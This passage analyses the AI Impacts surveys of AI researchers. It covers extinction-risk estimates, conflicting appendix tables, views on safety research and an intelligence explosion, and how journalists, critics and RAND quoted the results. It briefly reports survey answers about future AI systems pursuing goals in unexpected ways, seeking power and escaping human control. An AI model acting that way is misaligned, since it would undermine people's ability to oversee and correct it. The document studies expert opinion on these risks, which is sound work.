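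### Differences between groups, and two tables that conflict

Experienced and highly cited researchers were also concerned. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, as did 56% of those with over 10,000 citations and 48% of those with twenty or more years in their field. The median answer about extinction was 5% in both academia and industry. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe and North America, but they also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome.

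The appendix to the 2025 paper is also unreliable where it compares people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines with people who had thought little about them. In one table, 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought most gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In the next table, the median for that group is 5%. These figures can't both be right, because if 71% answered more than 10%, the median must be above 10% too. The 2024 preprint has the same two tables, so it doesn't resolve the contradiction.

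Other published figures suggest that the 71% is wrong. Across all 2,704 respondents, 38%, or about 1,020 people, gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%. If the 71% were right, about 1,000 of them would come from two groups: those who had thought most, and the 621 who had thought least, of whom 34% gave at least 10%. Only about 2% of the remaining 970 respondents could then have given at least 10%, although they had thought more than one of these groups and less than the other.

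Two figures in the same table may have been swapped. The table gives 41% as the share of those who had thought most who put more than 10% on an extremely *good* outcome, even though the other table gives them a median of 15% for it. If the 41% and the 71% have changed places, and "more than 10%" should read "at least 10%", the tables no longer conflict. The share of the remaining 970 who gave the worst outcome at least 10% is then 37%, which is between the 34% and the 41%.

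This is only an inference, so anyone quoting either table should first recompute the figures from the released answers. A gap of 71% to 34% would mean that thinking about the subject goes with a much darker view, while 41% to 34% would be a modest difference. Grace and colleagues note that even a real gap could arise either because thinking about the subject makes people worry or because worried people think about it more.

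### Safety research and Russell's argument

Support for safety research grew sharply between 2016 and 2022 and then levelled off. Agreement that Russell's argument about slightly wrong goals describes a serious problem followed the same pattern.

| Share of respondents who said that | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more or much more | 49% | 69% | 70% |
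| Society should prioritise it much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| It is harder or much harder than other AI problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| It is more or much more valuable to work on today than other AI problems | 8% | 27% | 31% |

Sources differ by one percentage point on some of the totals for safety research. The text of the 2016 paper gives 48%, and the 2025 paper gives 68% for 2022.

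Nearly all of the growth in support for safety research came from people choosing "much more". The question is about priority relative to the current level, so if safety research expanded between surveys, a steady 70% would mean that researchers wanted a higher level than before. The 70% may include people who don't fear extinction, since the examples in the question included making AI systems easier to interpret and policy research on spreading AI's benefits. Some people who do fear extinction may not support more safety research because, as Grace observed in 2017, a person who expects disaster may think the situation hopeless.

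Russell argues that a system optimising something that depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Over half of the 2023 respondents called this problem at least very important, but fewer than a third thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems. These views are compatible if the danger is distant or if today's systems are the wrong ones to study. The share who thought it more valuable to work on now had almost quadrupled since 2016.

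Many respondents expected AI to behave in ways that fit Russell's concern. In 2023, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. They were more doubtful that such systems would take actions to gain power, which was the only one of the eleven listed traits with a median answer below "even chance". Most (61%) also thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

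### An intelligence explosion

The answers about an intelligence explosion changed little between 2016 and 2023. In all three editions, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty. The median probability of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" was 10% within two years of HLMI, and within thirty years it was 50% in the 2016 edition and 60% in the later two.

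The median answer to whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct was "about even chance" in all three editions. In 2023, 29% of respondents called the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, and 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. A chart in the 2025 paper matches these labels to the wrong probability ranges. For example, it puts "quite likely" beside 0–20%, although the label meant 81–100% on the questionnaire.

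Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it substantial credence. That is fair for the first two years after HLMI, but over thirty years the median respondent expected both a dramatic speed-up and vastly superhuman machines. The HLMI date therefore matters even to someone who cares only about those later changes.

### Other worries and the preferred pace

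Extinction dominates discussion of the survey, but it was not the kind of danger that most respondents rated highest. Of the eleven scenarios that respondents rated in 2023, these five had the largest shares saying "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

- AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
- AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion (79%)
- dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
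- authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations (73%)
- AI worsens economic inequality (71%)

In four of these scenarios, people could be in full control of the AI and misusing it, or gaining from it at others' expense. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals was not among the top five. This can be consistent with the extinction answers, because the ratings combine likelihood with severity, and a respondent can consider deepfakes nearly certain and extinction a 5% risk.

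In 2023, 55% of the 671 respondents asked said that concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. In 2016, 74 respondents described such misunderstandings. The most common was underestimating how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress (13 people), followed by thinking that AI will control people or be in conflict with them (11).

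Respondents agreed on safety research but not on how fast AI should progress. When AI Impacts asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose somewhat or much slower, 27% the current speed, and 38% somewhat or much faster. They were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of falling behind a rival should not have influenced them. Only 5% chose "much slower", and a complete halt was not an option.

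## How the surveys were quoted, criticised and used

The median respondent put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from HLMI at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Journalists mostly presented that figure as reassuring in 2017 and as alarming in 2024.

### Coverage of the 2016 survey

AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* lists 23 outlets and blogs that covered the first survey, including *Newsweek*, the BBC and a Finnish technology magazine. Grace says the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. Most reports summarised the forecast dates, and several also discussed the economic effects. *Newsweek* wrote about universal basic income, and an Indian newspaper wrote about how India should modernise its jobs.

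Outlets that mentioned the 5% figure usually described it as low. The *Daily Mail* and the Finnish magazine *Tekniikan Maailma* treated it as good news, and *New Scientist* found it less alarming than the likely social upheaval.

*MIT Technology Review* was more critical, suggesting that "40 years" is a warning sign in any forecast because it is about the length of a working life, which lets experts place an event after their own retirement. AI Impacts replied that it had found no evidence for this. If the theory were right, senior researchers should have expected HLMI sooner than junior ones, but seniority did not predict the 2016 forecasts.

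Some of the coverage misreported a question about the board game Go. The survey asked when AI would win after playing only as many practice games as its human opponent. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a leading professional, had played far more. The blog Human Cusp nonetheless reported that AI had beaten people at Go much sooner than researchers predicted. The technology site ZDNet explained the condition about practice games.

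Alexander (2017), in *SSC Journal Club*, wrote that the 2016 survey seemed to be a "pretty good cross-section of mainstream opinion" because, unlike Müller and Bostrom's survey, it did not over-represent people from futurist conferences.

### The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction

The 2022 survey became well known months after its release. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of it, nine of them from the first five months of 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Five appeared in the *New York Times*, and the others include *The Economist*, Bloomberg, Vox and Politico. Some of the writers' arguments are clear from the titles, such as Vox's "The case for slowing down AI" and Politico's "We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety".

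One of the *New York Times* pieces was an essay by the historian Yuval Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticises the technology industry. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers whether they would board a plane if half its engineers said there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone on board. They then wrote that half of the over 700 leading academics and researchers in a survey gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. They also argued, as Fortune (2023) reported, that the race to dominate the market "should not set the speed" at which companies deploy AI.

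Harris also made a shorter version of the claim in a talk. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* quotes Harris as saying that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct "from our inability to control AI". Those words match the survey's question about loss of control, which had a median answer of 10%.

Only 162 of the 738 respondents answered that question. Sundin called the claim untrue in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk that AI will kill us*, finding that 81 of the 162 had given a probability of 10% or more. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also published a fact-check of the claim.

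Sundin's count is useful, but the small number of answers is a weak reason to reject the claim, because a random subset of respondents saw the question. The true share among people willing to take the survey was probably between 42% and 58%, and the much larger group who answered in 2023 gave nearly the same result. Harari and colleagues could have written nearly the same sentence by citing the 48% of 2022 respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI.

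The claim has other faults that matter more:

- **It combines a large sample with a question that few people saw.** "Over 700" is the number who took the survey.
- **It uses the question with the highest answers.** The median for extinction from "future AI advances" in general was 5%.
- **It describes the respondents too grandly.** One accepted paper was enough for an invitation, and 83% of the people contacted did not respond.
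- **In Harris's spoken version, it is only about extinction.** The question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. She adds that it may be a small part, because some of them wrote in other kinds of disaster.

The comparison with a plane is also misleading. Engineers can estimate the risk of one flight from tests of a finished aircraft, but the survey asked about machines that did not yet exist and set no time limit.

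BroBible's headline leaves out the 10% and says only that half of researchers believe AI "could" cause extinction. This probably understates their concern, since only a quarter of the 2022 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

People still quote the 2022 survey, although a larger one has replaced it. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about the dangers of superhuman AI, has a page called *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* that attributes the 48% figure to "738 attendees" of NeurIPS and ICML. The survey invited people with papers at those conferences, whether or not they attended, and 559 of them answered this question. In the 2023 survey the share was 38%, from almost five times as many answers, which makes it the better choice for a current figure.

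### The headlines of January 2024

Much of the coverage of the 2023 results led with the risk figure. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The median had not changed since 2016, but AI Impacts was now also asking about extinction directly, which made it easier to put in a headline, and readers had spent a year with ChatGPT.

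Several outlets misdescribed the 5% figure, which was a median. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, called it the mean prediction, and IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called it an average. The means were all higher, so these reports made researchers look less worried than the actual means would have.

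Among the optimists, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Gizmodo reported this as roughly half of them giving extinction a "non-zero" chance, but the 48% excludes everyone who answered between 1% and 4%.

VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* led with the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It kept the condition that science continues undisrupted, which many summaries drop, but its full headline rounded the forecast to 20 years.

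In its own, more careful announcement, AI Impacts wrote that median respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at "5% or more", and that between a third and a half of participants put it at 10% or more, depending on the question. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz headed a section of *AI Impacts Survey* "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

The survey brought Grace public attention. In September 2024, TIME (2024) profiled her in its list of influential people in AI and described the survey at length.

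### Researchers who refused to take part

*Scientific American* interviewed several researchers whom AI Impacts had invited. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, does not usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracts people who get less email or strongly want to be heard, "so more junior people". The respondents had worked in their area for a median of five years, which is consistent with her guess.

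Critics also worry that people who fear AI are especially keen to take the survey. Grace replies that the 5% median doesn't depend on them, because it is the same among respondents who had thought little about the subject and so are unlikely to have taken the survey because of it.

This is a good answer to the worry about enthusiasts, but it can't show what sceptics such as Dietterich would have said. Grace thinks few people refuse because of their opinions. In the 2024 edition, the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Twelve did, and two of them said that, among other motives, they wanted to prevent certain consequences of such research. One named advocacy for slowing AI progress, and the other named "long-term" risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Grace takes this to suggest that opinion might explain about 10% of refusals, but considers even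 that unlikely and says the effect on the results would be small.

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. For a rough calculation, suppose that a tenth of the non-respondents refused because they thought the subject silly and would all have answered below 5%, and that the other non-respondents think like the respondents. The share giving at least 5% would then fall to 53%, and the median would still be 5%. For the median to drop below 5%, about one in six non-respondents would have to be sceptics of this kind. Two out of twelve is the same proportion, but twelve volunteers are far too few to show what thousands of non-respondents thought.

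People may also recognise the organisers and choose whether to respond on that basis. While recruiting for the 2022 survey, Grace sent small batches of invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or with none. Each combination got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because other parts of the email varied too. Even a careful experiment could miss a bias in who responds, since a logo could attract worried researchers and repel an equal number of sceptical ones without changing the total.

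Margaret Mitchell also objected that the six venues in the 2023 survey did not include FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish there might well have given more weight to present harms such as discrimination. But these conferences are much smaller than NeurIPS or AAAI, so including them could hardly have changed the median of the whole sample.

### Questions that seem to assume the danger

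Dietterich told *Scientific American* that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He cited the instruction to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, an assumption not every researcher accepts. He said that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

Dietterich's objection fairly describes the question about HLMI's long-run effects, because a researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible still has to divide 100% among its consequences. But the questions about extinction don't assume HLMI will exist. They ask about "future AI advances" or about losing control of advanced AI, and someone who expects neither to amount to much can write 0%. Their mean answers were higher than the mean for the HLMI question, which is the opposite of what Dietterich's objection implies.

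Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He complained that the survey asks people to speculate about extinction without saying how it would happen, how capable the AI would be or when it would exist. He called such vague ideas "dangerous" because they distract from more urgent problems. Because of this vagueness, two respondents who both wrote 5% may have imagined entirely different events. But it probably didn't inflate the numbers, since respondents gave higher answers to the question that specified a mechanism, loss of control, than to the one that didn't.

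Grace replies to both critics that the public needs to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She also says the survey does not push the subject on respondents from the start. Half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

Another way to avoid leading people is to ask an open question, as a team at University College London did when it asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Karanam, who did most of the coding by hand, calls the results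 a "clear corrective" to the media's interest in extinction.

These results correct the impression that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. They don't contradict the 5% median, since AI Impacts' own respondents also rated false information a greater concern than an AI catastrophe. The 3.4% is also a narrow count, because Karanam puts worries about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories. If no answer fell into more than one of the four categories, they add up to about 10%.

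Grace considers the UCL survey weaker than her own. Its response rate was 4%, its organisers chose whom to invite by a method that outsiders can't check, and they seem to have excluded about 20% of the completed questionnaires. These criticisms are reasonable, but neither survey can replace the other, because the UCL question shows what comes to mind first and AI Impacts' questions show what people say when asked for a number.

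### Funders and friends

*Scientific American* noted that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has made AI one of its main concerns. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's work on AI, said more and more people were reconsidering "letting effective altruism set the agenda" for AI and its regulation.

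The links go beyond money. In the 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues thank dozens of people for their help, including William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders; Alexander Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy; and Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to work on AI risk. They also thank people outside the movement, such as the statistician Nate Silver.

Grace told *Scientific American* that criticism of this kind is "probably hard to head off". She said she had written one of the best articles on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that opinions at AI Impacts are "more all over the place than people think".

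The funders are unlikely to have changed the answers, which are public, but they may have influenced the choice of questions. An organisation with different backers might also have asked for the probability of mass unemployment or dictatorship, which would have given newspapers numbers to print besides the probability of extinction. AI Impacts added the eleven worrying scenarios in 2023, most of them unrelated to extinction, but it asked respondents only how much concern each one deserved. "86% are concerned about deepfakes" is a less striking headline than a 5% chance of human extinction.

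### Whether researchers can forecast

Dietterich doubted that most respondents had carried out "a careful risk analysis", and noted that the survey did not require them to back up their predictions. He would rather fund research into each risk and benefit. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* reports a similar objection from Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University, who said that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record". The article cites 2012 research that found experts' long-term predictions about AI were no more accurate than non-experts'.

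Grace and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their respondents are experts in AI but not in forecasting, and that specialists in other subjects have often forecast badly. The answers differ so widely that most must be wrong. The authors add that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging works only if the errors point in different directions, however, and the misses on mathematics show that a whole field can err in the same direction.

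It is unclear whether skilled forecasters predict AI better than AI experts do. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with various groups' predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is evidence against the idea that general forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of AI, at least for predicting near-term capabilities. It provides little evidence about extinction risk, which superforecasters rated much lower than AI experts did.

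Grace gives two reasons for collecting the guesses even if they are unreliable. First, the survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk, whatever its actual probability. People used to say that none of them did, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. Second, Grace argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to regulate a technology or speed it up depends on beliefs about its benefits and harms, even if nobody states them.

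The first reason is stronger, because a survey can refute "no researcher is worried" just by honestly reporting what researchers think. The second supports using the forecasts when there is nothing better, but it doesn't establish how far a government should trust them. Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates and responding with more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers.

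A related doubt is whether people who write 5% mean something far smaller, since few of them are used to thinking about tiny risks. Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant a fraction of 1%.

The authors concede the criticism about wording more fully than any other. They write in the 2025 paper that if seemingly unimportant changes in a question lead to large changes in the answers, then "even aggregate answers to any particular question are not an accurate guide". Their remedy is to ask the question in several ways and publish the differences. But the paper's abstract gives 2047 and 2116 without the separate dates for the two framings, so anyone who reads only the abstract won't learn how much the form of the question changes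 the date.

### Mistaking a capability forecast for an adoption forecast

Policy researchers, like journalists, use the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is a 2026 review of forecasting methods from RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. Its summary compares the survey's 2047 date with central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and models based on computing power. It then describes the estimate for full automation of labor (FAOL) as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

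That is wrong, because the FAOL question, like the HLMI one, told respondents to ignore adoption.

The researchers surveyed were never asked how quickly employers would use the machines. Treating HLMI as a question about capability and FAOL as one about deployment mistakes a contradiction in the survey for a finding about the economy. The 69 years between 2047 and 2116 would then be the researchers' estimate of how long the economy takes to adopt the technology, and a labour ministry could conclude that it had until the next century to prepare.

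The mistake is easy to make, since a gap between invention and use would neatly explain the two dates. RAND says that language models did most of the drafting and that people directed, checked and revised the text, but there is no way to tell where the error came from. At least one outlet got the distinction right nine years earlier. The South African site 2OceansVibe noted in its 2017 report on the first survey that some jobs might not be automated even though they could be.

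RAND recommends using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and warns against planning around a single date. This advice suits the survey well. A government that followed it would prepare for HLMI in the 2030s as well as for much later dates, and the error about FAOL would do less harm.

### The 2024 edition and newer panels

In early 2026 RAND still called the 2023 survey the most recent large survey of experts. AI Impacts has since released results from Grace's 2024 edition as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that respondents again expected advanced AI earlier than before, but AI Impacts' short introduction gives no dates. The introduction also calls the 2024 edition the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

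The 2024 edition had fewer respondents than the 2023 edition, which makes the two harder to compare. Grace mentions that the 2024 team wrote to "tens of thousands" of people. If that means at least 20,000, the response rate was 8% or less, about half the rate in 2023. Differences in who replied could then explain more of any change in the forecasts.

Other surveys suggest that researchers have become more cautious about the speed of AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% preferred slower progress, but that question didn't include stopping as an option, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

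The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same experts repeatedly, so unlike AI Impacts' surveys, which used separate samples, it can show whether individuals change their minds. Its results are easy to misreport. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, experts guessed what share of the panel would later pick a scenario, and the institute first presented these guesses as the scenario's probability, then changed the wording after readers objected.
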